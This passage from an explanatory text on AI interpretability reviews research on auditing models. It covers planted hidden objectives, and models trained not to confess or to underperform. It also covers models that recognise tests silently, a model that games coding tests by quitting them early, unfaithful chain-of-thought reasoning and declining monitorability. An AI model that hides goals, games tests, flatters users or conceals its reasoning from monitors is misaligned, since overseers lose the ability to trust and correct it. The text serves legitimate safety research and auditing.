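Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a bolder claim: interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run the system at will is both. Shen describes what people trust a model to do as a "trust contract", which specifies the data the model will face, the tasks it must perform on them and what counts as success. The model's trustworthiness is then a probability:

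P(the model succeeds on the contract | B)

B is all the available evidence about the model's behaviour. How much evidence a person can gather depends on their access to the model, which Shen divides into four levels:

- **Level 0:** the person does not know that the model exists.
- **Level 1:** the person knows about it but has only a limited ability to run it.
- **Level 2:** the person can run it at will but cannot see how it works.
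- **Level 3:** the person can run it at will and understand how it works.

Someone at level 2 can run the model on any data and any task, so they can collect evidence about any behaviour the contract mentions. Shen concludes that level 2 is sufficient and level 3 is unnecessary. Shen also points out that programmers test complicated programs even after reading them. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about bugs in a program because he had proved it correct but had not tried it.

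The argument that a model must be run before it is trusted is convincing for large networks, since nobody should rely on a complicated system they have only read about. Shen allows, however, that knowing a model's internals can be enough if both the model and the contract are simple.

The first half is true in principle but can require an impractical number of tests. The coding assistant in the earlier example adds a security hole when a prompt mentions a date after 2027. If a fraction p of prompts mention such a date, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in 100,000, a company that tries 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300,000 prompts. A computer can run that many, but they must resemble the prompts people will write later, and people may rarely mention such dates before 2028.

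Shen concedes that gathering enough evidence can take enormous effort and that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed. Shen also counts explanations as one source of evidence about behaviour. For example, if an explanation shows that an image classifier relies on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, people can predict that it will mislabel pictures of spoons without sauce. The practical dispute is therefore about which kind of evidence reveals more faults for the same effort.

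### What tests leave out

People who want explanations reply that testers try only the situations they think of, so being able to run any input is of little use if testers don't know which inputs to try.

Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, takes this reply seriously but admits in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. The gains so far seem to have come mostly from behavioural testing, ad hoc changes to training and careful software design. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree. People noticed the behaviour, worked out its causes informally, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's internal mechanisms to detect or solve the problem.

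Potts nevertheless defends interpretability research. He argues that neural networks are closed systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. He also lists cases in which studying a network's internals led to better designs. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on huge amounts of adversarial testing in the near term and also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term. He expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

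Potts wrote in August 2025, before Anthropic used a steering vector to expose the misleading test result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That work is closer to the success story he said he lacked, although the researchers still measured the result by testing the model's behaviour.

### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can count the faults that a method misses only in models whose faults they already know, so they usually plant the faults themselves.

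A fair comparison also requires the auditors to make an equal effort. Suppose one auditor uses an internal tool, asks a model 500 questions and finds its fault, while another has no tool, asks 20 questions and finds nothing. The first auditor may have succeeded because of the extra questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, describe a related problem, which they call the elicitation confounder. If ordinary questioning could have revealed the behaviour, success with an internal tool does not show that the tool helped.

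Researchers must count false alarms too, because a method that flagged every network would catch every faulty one. Suppose 5 of 100 networks are faulty, and a method flags 4 of them along with 19 of the 95 sound ones. It has caught 80% of the faulty networks, but only 4 of its 23 warnings (17%) are correct, so an engineer who investigates every warning will spend most of her time on sound networks.

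### Finding spurious features in images

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the best-known successes. It compares two image classifiers, a neural network and one that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both were very good at recognising horses in the test photographs.

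The researchers used a feature-attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides the output among the pixels as scores. The highest scores were on the horse and rider for the neural network, but in the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag in that corner naming the picture's source.

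Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs to check. Without the tag, the older classifier was much less likely to label a photograph "horse", while the neural network's output hardly changed. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

The neural network also had a fault. It had learned to use the padding around photographs to recognise aeroplanes. Software had added this padding to make the photographs square, and around aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. People missed the fault when they examined the network's heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes of object. The researchers found it with a program that groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of images.

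Nobody had planted these faults, and the usual accuracy test had missed them. But Lapuschkin and colleagues did not compare their method with an equal effort at testing. Someone who tried the classifiers on horse photographs from another collection might have seen the older one's accuracy fall, but would still have had to work out why. In a third example, a network got high scores in a pinball video game by nudging the table and ignoring the flippers. The researchers noticed this from heatmaps, but anyone watching the game could have seen it.

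In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class. To confirm that a model relied on this spurious feature, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and measured how often the model switched to the class it had been paired with in training. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every feature.

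They then compared the two kinds of model using feature attributions, concept activation (TCAV, described earlier) and lists of the training images that most influenced an output. Attributions and concept activation could reveal a visible feature, such as the tag, if the researchers already knew what to look for, but were less effective for blur. When the researchers looked only at images without the spurious feature, as an engineer unaware of the feature might, none of the methods reliably distinguished the spurious models from the normal ones. Attributions also wrongly suggested that a normal model relied on a tag.

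Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Some participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious features. No kind of explanation helped people detect the problem without a warning. Among those who were warned, only concept activation helped, and only for visible features.

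This is stronger evidence than the wolf and husky experiment, which had no control group. It also suggests that these explanations are of limited use, because they did worst on faults that an engineer does not already suspect, which are the ones she needs help finding. If she already suspects the hospital tag, she can test it without a heatmap by pasting the tag onto other X-rays and running the model again, as the researchers did.

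*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation, and argues that some types may reveal spurious features nobody suspected. But a computed score can detect a difference between explanations that a person would miss, so the paper does not overturn the result with 200 people.

### A language model with a hidden objective

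Language models make the problem harder because developers can train one to conceal its faults. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams audit such a model without knowing its objective. The model had learned to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, a program that grades a chatbot's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

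Access to the training data seems to have mattered a great deal. The model had learned about reward models' supposed biases from invented documents describing research at Oxford, and an auditor who could search the data could find those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success on this task depended crucially on this access. The result therefore shows that well-equipped people can uncover a hidden objective, but it gives little reason to credit internal methods in particular. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another audit, in which investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

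### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a version of the same model to test natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into ordinary sentences. They train two copies of a language model to work together. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h from the model under study and writes a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

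L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the reconstructed activation. On the researchers' scale, a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The autoencoders they studied scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could in theory develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. They found little sign of a code, since rewording the text or translating it into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly.

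The texts contain false statements, such as the claim that a poem's context included the words "Wearing my white jacket". General themes are more reliable than details, and so are statements that recur at several points in a passage. People can check statements about a passage by reading it, but statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the texts repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model answered in Russian, and even before the user had mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they confirmed it by finding some with a question translated into English and an answer left in the original language.

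In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this.

The audit also looked for signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for a popular set of programming problems and under 1% for real conversations. The signs became more common when researchers pushed the activations towards a "this is a test" direction, and usually less common when they made the tests more realistic. These results are good evidence that the method detects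 something related to test recognition, but the method does not give the true rate. On one test involving blackmail, it found signs less often than the model openly mentioned being tested.

In the hidden-objective benchmark, an AI agent acted as the auditor and had to discover that the model was exploiting known errors in reward models. When agents had no access to the training data, those with the autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time. Those without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other internal tools such as sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder clearly improved the results, but the best method still failed in about six runs out of seven.

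The advantage depended on what else the auditor could use. Agents that could search the early training data, which included the invented Oxford documents, did well by searching alone, and the autoencoder added no benefit. Where it did help, it mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to a single cause. It did not significantly increase the number of these behaviours they found. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules gave too little. The change may be reasonable, but it makes the comparison less independent of the method. The benchmark's only target is a faulty model, so it cannot show how often the autoencoder would produce a false alarm about a sound one.

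### Comparing audits across many models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test by training 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and had to include the correct behaviour among its ten guesses.

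With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were behavioural and used another AI model to write many varied prompts, such as the start of a document for the target model to continue. Three such tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Internal tools helped a little on the easiest models, where the average rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing. One internal tool, which pushed activations towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%, because it often made models admit to faults they did not have and the agent pursued these false admissions.

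Some internal tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions. In another case, features about AI regulation helped the agent find a model's bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. Two of the behavioural tools did better, with 15 of 16. A more skilful auditor might get more from the internal tools. The scoring also ignores false alarms, since the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

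Zhong and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They trained 720 small language models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from a table of ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor saw the same ten examples of a model's decisions whichever tool it had, and then predicted the model's other decisions. The table shows the percentage of these predictions that were correct.

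| Information given to the auditor | Model not trained to explain | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model was the best method when its answers were truthful, but worse than having no explanation when they were not. Relevance patching, which uses the network's internal calculations to score how much each fact contributed to a decision, helped in all three cases. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching scores depended mostly on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule, while scores from most other internal tools depended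 more on which fact was being scored.

They also measured how well the auditor identified the facts in each rule, using a score that penalises both wrong guesses and omissions. For models not trained to explain themselves, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. The tool therefore helped the auditor identify the relevant facts much more than it helped with predictions, which improved by about five points. With only three examples instead of ten, its advantage in predictions grew to about ten points when the model gave no explanation or a false one. With more examples, the advantage shrank. This fits Shen's concession that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed, since an auditor with plenty of examples can learn much of the same by testing.

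These rules are far simpler than a real model's faults, and the models were small. The failures are still informative, because there is little reason to trust a method in a harder audit if it cannot recover a rule about four facts.

Some planted faults are also easier to detect from a model's outputs than others. *How to train your model organism* (October 2026) describes audits of medical language models with planted biases about race or gender. Behavioural audits succeeded much more often on models that frequently stated their bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Testing on such models will therefore make behavioural audits look more effective than testing on models that rarely state their bias. Nobody yet knows which kind is more like a model that acquires a fault during ordinary training, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying auditing tools on many different kinds of model.

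## Whether explanations are faithful

In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, a false explanation left the auditor slightly worse off than no explanation. A false explanation may also lead a loan applicant to change the wrong thing, or an engineer to repair a part that works. Even people who would rather test a network than explain it may use explanations to decide what to test, and a false one will lead them to test the wrong things.

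Readable models reduce the risk but don't always remove it, since a concept bottleneck model may report "white gills" whenever it sees moss.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the mushroom network classified a death cap as edible because of the kitchen table in the photo, and two methods each produce a map to explain why. One map highlights the table, so it is faithful. The other is unfaithful because it highlights the cap and gills, which the network didn't use. Most people would still find the unfaithful map more plausible and think the faithful one was a mistake, because a mushroom expert would look at the cap and gills.

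Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should not use people's ratings to measure faithfulness. The raters don't know what the network computed, so they can only judge whether an explanation matches their own reasoning. Comparing an explanation with evidence that people have marked in advance has the same problem, because a method can score well by highlighting the marked evidence even if the network didn't use it.

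They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because a critic can always find an input on which a simplified explanation is wrong. They recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, so that people can decide whether it is faithful enough for their purpose.

Faithfulness is difficult to test because researchers have no independent record of a network's reasons to compare an explanation with. Jacovi and Goldberg find that most tests depend on at least one of three assumptions: that models with the same outputs reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, and that each part of the input contributes separately. Each assumption can be false. The first fails in the mushroom example, where a rule about wood and a rule about gills gave identical answers on all 200 of the developer's test photographs.

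### Deletion tests

The most common test of a feature attribution is to delete the parts of the input that it ranks highest and see how much the output falls:

fall = f(x) − f(x without the k highest-ranked parts)

In the earlier LIME example, with k = 1, the output falls by 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 for a map that ranks the table first and by 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 for a map that ranks the mushroom first, so the test correctly gives the first map the higher score. Researchers usually repeat the deletion for several values of k and average the results. Some also do the reverse, keeping only the highest-ranked parts and checking that the output stays about the same.

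The test may give a map too much credit, because hiding part of a photograph also makes it unlike the photographs the network was trained on. The network's score may fall because the picture has a grey hole in the middle, not because the hidden part mattered. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to correct for this by deleting the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and then training a new network on the damaged images. If the deleted pixels had been important, the new network should do badly.

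Retraining made a large difference. After the researchers deleted 90% of the pixels at random, a retrained network still classified about 64% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 77% for intact photographs. Several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels. However, retraining produces a different network, which may learn to use whatever pixels remain. The benchmark therefore measures which pixels contain useful information about the task, and the original network may not have used them.

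Deletion also works badly when a network has two sufficient reasons for its answer. Suppose it outputs 1, for "edible", if it detects wood or a brown cap, and the photograph has both. The output changes only if both are deleted, so a test with k = 1 gives a map no credit for ranking either one first.

Finally, the test's result depends on what replaces the deleted part. Grey, a blur and the average colour can produce different falls in the model's output, and so change which explanation method ranks best. A method such as LIME, which computes its scores by greying out patches, has an advantage in a test that also greys out patches.

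### Randomisation tests

Julius Adebayo and five colleagues (2018) devised a more basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the researchers destroy that learning. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. After each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original.

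Simple gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed as they should, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the activations of a late layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, which was popular for its sharp pictures, hardly changed until the researchers randomized the layers nearest the input. Someone could therefore have offered such a map as an explanation of a network whose upper layers had random weights.

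In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a network could only memorise which label went with which image. Guided backpropagation again produced much the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. Outlines are plausible explanations of how a network classifies objects, which may be why people had trusted these maps.

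A method that fails this test cannot reveal much about what the upper layers have learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a method passes if its maps depend on the weights in any way, even if it only uses them to pick a random patch of the photograph.

### Disagreement between methods

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what happens when people apply several attribution methods to the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said the methods often disagreed. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data about defendants and borrowers, and on news articles and photographs.

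The researchers measured agreement partly by the share of the k most important features that two methods have in common. If one method's top three reasons for refusing a loan are income, debt and age, and another's are income, postcode and years of employment, their agreement is one third. The researchers also checked whether methods ranked features in the same order and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the output. The methods often disagreed on all of these measures. When shown such conflicts, most practitioners either used rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method, or did not know what to do.

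Methods that disagree may all be correct, because they may measure different things. In the network that needs wood or a brown cap, deleting either feature alone changes nothing, so a deletion method scores both at 0. Shapley values score each at 0.5, because each is added first in half of the possible orders, and the first one added raises the output from 0 to 1. Both sets of scores are correct, but the danger is that a loan applicant or a doctor sees only the scores and doesn't know what they measure. People can also deliberately change a model or its input so that the explanation misleads while the output stays the same.

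### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) shows that a large family of attribution methods, including SHAP, cannot be used to reliably answer some of the questions people apply them to, no matter how carefully the scores are computed.

The core of the argument appears in a model with only one feature. Suppose a bank's network predicts from income alone that an applicant has a 0.6 chance of repaying, and the average prediction for all applicants is 0.4. SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the two. Since there is only one score, income gets

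0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2

The applicant wants to know whether earning £1,000 more would help. She cannot learn this from the score, because the network's curve could be rising or falling where it passes through 0.6. Two networks with the same prediction for her and the same average would give her the same score, even if a raise would help her with one and hurt her with the other.

The general theorems treat this as a hypothesis test. Someone looks at the scores and guesses whether the output will rise or fall when a feature increases slightly. Sensitivity is the share of rises they identify correctly, and specificity is the share of falls. A person who ignores the scores and guesses "rise" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, using the scores cannot raise this sum above 1. They prove similar results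 for finding spurious features and for advising people how to get a different decision.

The theorems assume that the method is complete, meaning that its scores add up, and linear, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. LIME and simple gradients generally do not, so the theorems leave open how well they work.

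The theorems also assume that the model's function could take almost any shape, as a neural network's can. They therefore do not apply to linear models. If the bank's model had to be a straight line and the average applicant earned £20,000, a score of +0.2 for someone earning £30,000 would imply that each extra £1,000 adds 0.02. The theorems also do not show that SHAP fails on most real networks, which may be smoother than the worst case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's methods, describes the result as showing that no attribution method meets intuitive requirements for broad classes of model. This is a wider claim than Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

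A person who can run the model can enter an income of £31,000 and see the output, rather than infer the answer from scores. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the model repeatedly, which can work better than a complicated attribution method once someone has defined the question precisely.

### The dispute over attention

Some researchers hoped to avoid these problems by reading an explanation directly from the network. Many language models contain attention weights, which determine how much information the model takes from each position in a text. The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1, and the result is a weighted sum:

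c = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the information at position i. If a model that classifies film reviews puts a weight of 0.8 on "dreadful", that word still may not explain the classification.

Jain and Wallace (2019) rejected this inference in *Attention is not Explanation*. In the networks they studied, the weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and leave the prediction almost unchanged. This can happen when v₁ and v₂ contain much the same information. If both equal 3, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Jain and Wallace argued that weights cannot be the reason for a prediction if completely different weights would have produced it too.

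Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) pointed out in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, after training, and so had not shown that any network would learn the alternatives. They trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different weights and found that this was harder, by an amount that depended on the dataset. They also found that on some datasets a network did just as well with equal weights on every word, so attention could hardly explain its predictions there.

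The two sides disagree more about what an explanation is than about the experiments. Jain and Wallace require an explanation to be faithful, which they take to mean that no very different explanation would account for the decision equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers use "explanation" for any plausible account of a decision. They also argue that finding a second explanation does not refute the first, because attention might provide one of several explanations.

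Like Jain and Wallace, an auditor should want more than a plausible explanation. But Jain and Wallace also want the explanation to be unique, which is very hard to achieve and remains difficult with methods that look much deeper into a network.

### Many circuits in one network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers change a network's activations and observe the effects, which gives them stronger evidence than a heatmap provides. That evidence may still fit several explanations. Identifiability means that the evidence singles out one of them.

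In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit, which nobody could do for GPT-2. In one network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had more than 500 interpretations as a combination of logical steps such as "and" and "or".

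The researchers also tried writing down an algorithm first and then looking for it inside the network. Several different algorithms passed the usual causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network. Someone who found only one of these explanations would have had a perfect score and no sign that there were others.

In a simpler case, suppose two units in the mushroom network, u₁ and u₂, both detect a ring on the stem, and the network reports a ring if either is active. One researcher removes everything except u₁, finds that the network still detects rings, and concludes that u₁ is the ring detector. Another does the same with u₂. Both circuits work perfectly and each contain one unit, so preferring the simpler explanation cannot decide between them.

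*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several parts of a network are each sufficient for the same behaviour. For example, when researchers disabled the heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy a name, backup heads took over. The paper distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, in which the data fail to separate rival explanations, as when the rules about wood and gills fitted every photograph. More restrictive assumptions about what counts as an explanation can help with underspecification, but overdetermination requires further experiments on the network.

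### Treating explanations as statistical claims

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis then found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested so many small regions that some matched by chance, and researchers at the time commonly did not correct for this.

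Networks with random weights produce similar results. The paper reports an analysis of a randomised copy of BERT, an early language model, on 300 sentences from film reviews. The copy had learned nothing, but a probe trained on its activations could still predict better than chance whether a sentence was positive. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so the probe can learn which activations go with positive sentences. A successful probe therefore does not show that the network has learned about sentiment.

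The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised networks and compare the results. If a probe is 85% accurate on the trained network and 75% accurate on random ones, only ten percentage points can be attributed to training. With B randomised networks, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/(B + 1), so as few as 20 are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can also randomise only some of the layers, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained copy, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out.

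Such comparisons catch explanations that would fit a random network, but they cannot choose between u₁ and u₂. For that, the paper defines an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about the network, and measures its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer predicted by e)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. The researcher must specify which questions matter, which explanations are allowed and how to calculate D. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error.

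Three possible explanations of the ring detector are that only u₁ matters, that only u₂ matters, and that either one is enough. D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

| Question | What the network does | Only u₁ matters | Only u₂ matters | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a ring | Reports a ring | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Photograph without a ring | Reports no ring | Correct | Correct | Correct |
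| Ring, with u₁ switched off | Reports a ring | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Ring, with u₂ switched off | Reports a ring | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Average error | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

All three explanations are perfect on the first two questions, but adding the other two rules out all but one. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which questions will distinguish between the remaining explanations, so the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence instead of picking one.

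### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar argument using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal evidence. In the mushroom network, the levels would be:

1. **Association.** Photographs that activate the "wood grain" feature more often get the label "edible".
2. **Intervention.** Subtracting the feature from the activations lowers the score for "edible" on average.
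3. **Counterfactual.** This particular death cap would have got the label "poisonous" if the feature had been absent.

Evidence that a network encodes a concept, or that people can use the concept to control the network, does not establish that the network ordinarily uses it. If a probe detects wood grain, the information is present, but later layers may ignore it. A steering vector that changes the output gives people a way to control the network, but the network may not use that direction in its ordinary operation, and the vector may mix several concepts.

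Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about models' internals, and judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. In a typical example, researchers show that disabling a circuit changes a behaviour, then call it "the" circuit for that behaviour. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so it measures ambiguous wording more than false findings.

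They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable with present methods. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases. A researcher can run the same photograph through the network twice and switch off a unit the second time, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient both treatments at the same moment. But the researcher cannot easily check whether switching off the unit removed only information about wood grain.

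The main reply to both papers is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's chess concepts even though nobody had proved that only those concepts fitted its activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* would judge such work by its results on well-chosen tasks. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it.

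Joshi and colleagues argue that an explanation that works on one set of examples may not work on another. Their evidence includes edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. If several explanations fit the first examples but imply different results on new ones, a researcher who picks the wrong explanation will make wrong predictions about the new examples.

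How much this matters depends on what someone wants to do. A person who only wants to know whether the mushroom network can detect rings can use either one-unit explanation, because both imply that it can. An engineer who wants to stop the network from detecting rings cannot rely on either, because switching off u₁ alone will not stop it. An explanation need not be unique, but the explanations that fit the evidence should agree on the question at hand. Checking this requires knowing the other explanations, so the pragmatic reply weakens the demand for identifiability but does not remove it.

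### Written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the explanation people are most likely to read. It can be wrong about how the model did even a simple task. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

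Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so their text might be a more faithful record of how they reached the answer than an explanation given afterward. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that gave away an answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had almost certainly used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

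Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only one time in four on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Claude's texts that left out the hint were about 1.4 times as long as those that mentioned it, so Claude was not just being brief. Many of the texts that left it out went through the options one by one, as if the model had worked out the answer that way.

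Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The researchers' preliminary evidence suggests that the models were biased towards one answer and produced reasons to fit it. The rate of such unfaithful reasoning reached 13% for one model in commercial use, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

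These low rates do not contradict Anthropic's result. The first experiment creates a situation in which an omission is easy to detect, while the second detects unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to a contradiction. Neither measures how often written reasoning is unfaithful overall. The hints also required very little thought, so a model could use one without writing anything about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reasoning models can use the text as part of the computation. When a problem is too long for a model to solve in its activations alone, the model has to do more of the computation in the text.

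An incomplete account can also help catch misbehaviour. Naru News describes an OpenAI study of a model that cheated on programming tasks by quitting the tests early so that it appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. One revealing sentence was enough for the monitor to catch the cheating, without a full description of how the model reached its decision. But when the researchers trained another model not to write such sentences, it still cheated, though less often, and stopped mentioning it.

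### Why newer models' reasoning reveals less

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) described reading a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. However, OpenAI's report on its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so the drop was not simply a result of Astra writing less.

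Anthropic's evidence is less direct. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is better at solving problems without written reasoning, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the text. This does not show that the text it does write is less faithful.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes. It uses two indirect measures: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes there. The first increases as models get better at predicting text, which researchers measure by perplexity:

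perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token (roughly, a word) that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity and some changes to a network's design improve a model's ability to reason without writing text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

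If this is right, the problem will be hard to avoid, because lower perplexity is one of the main things developers want from training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that the problem and lower perplexity go together, and asks every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that the UK government's AI Security Institute has found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it expected.

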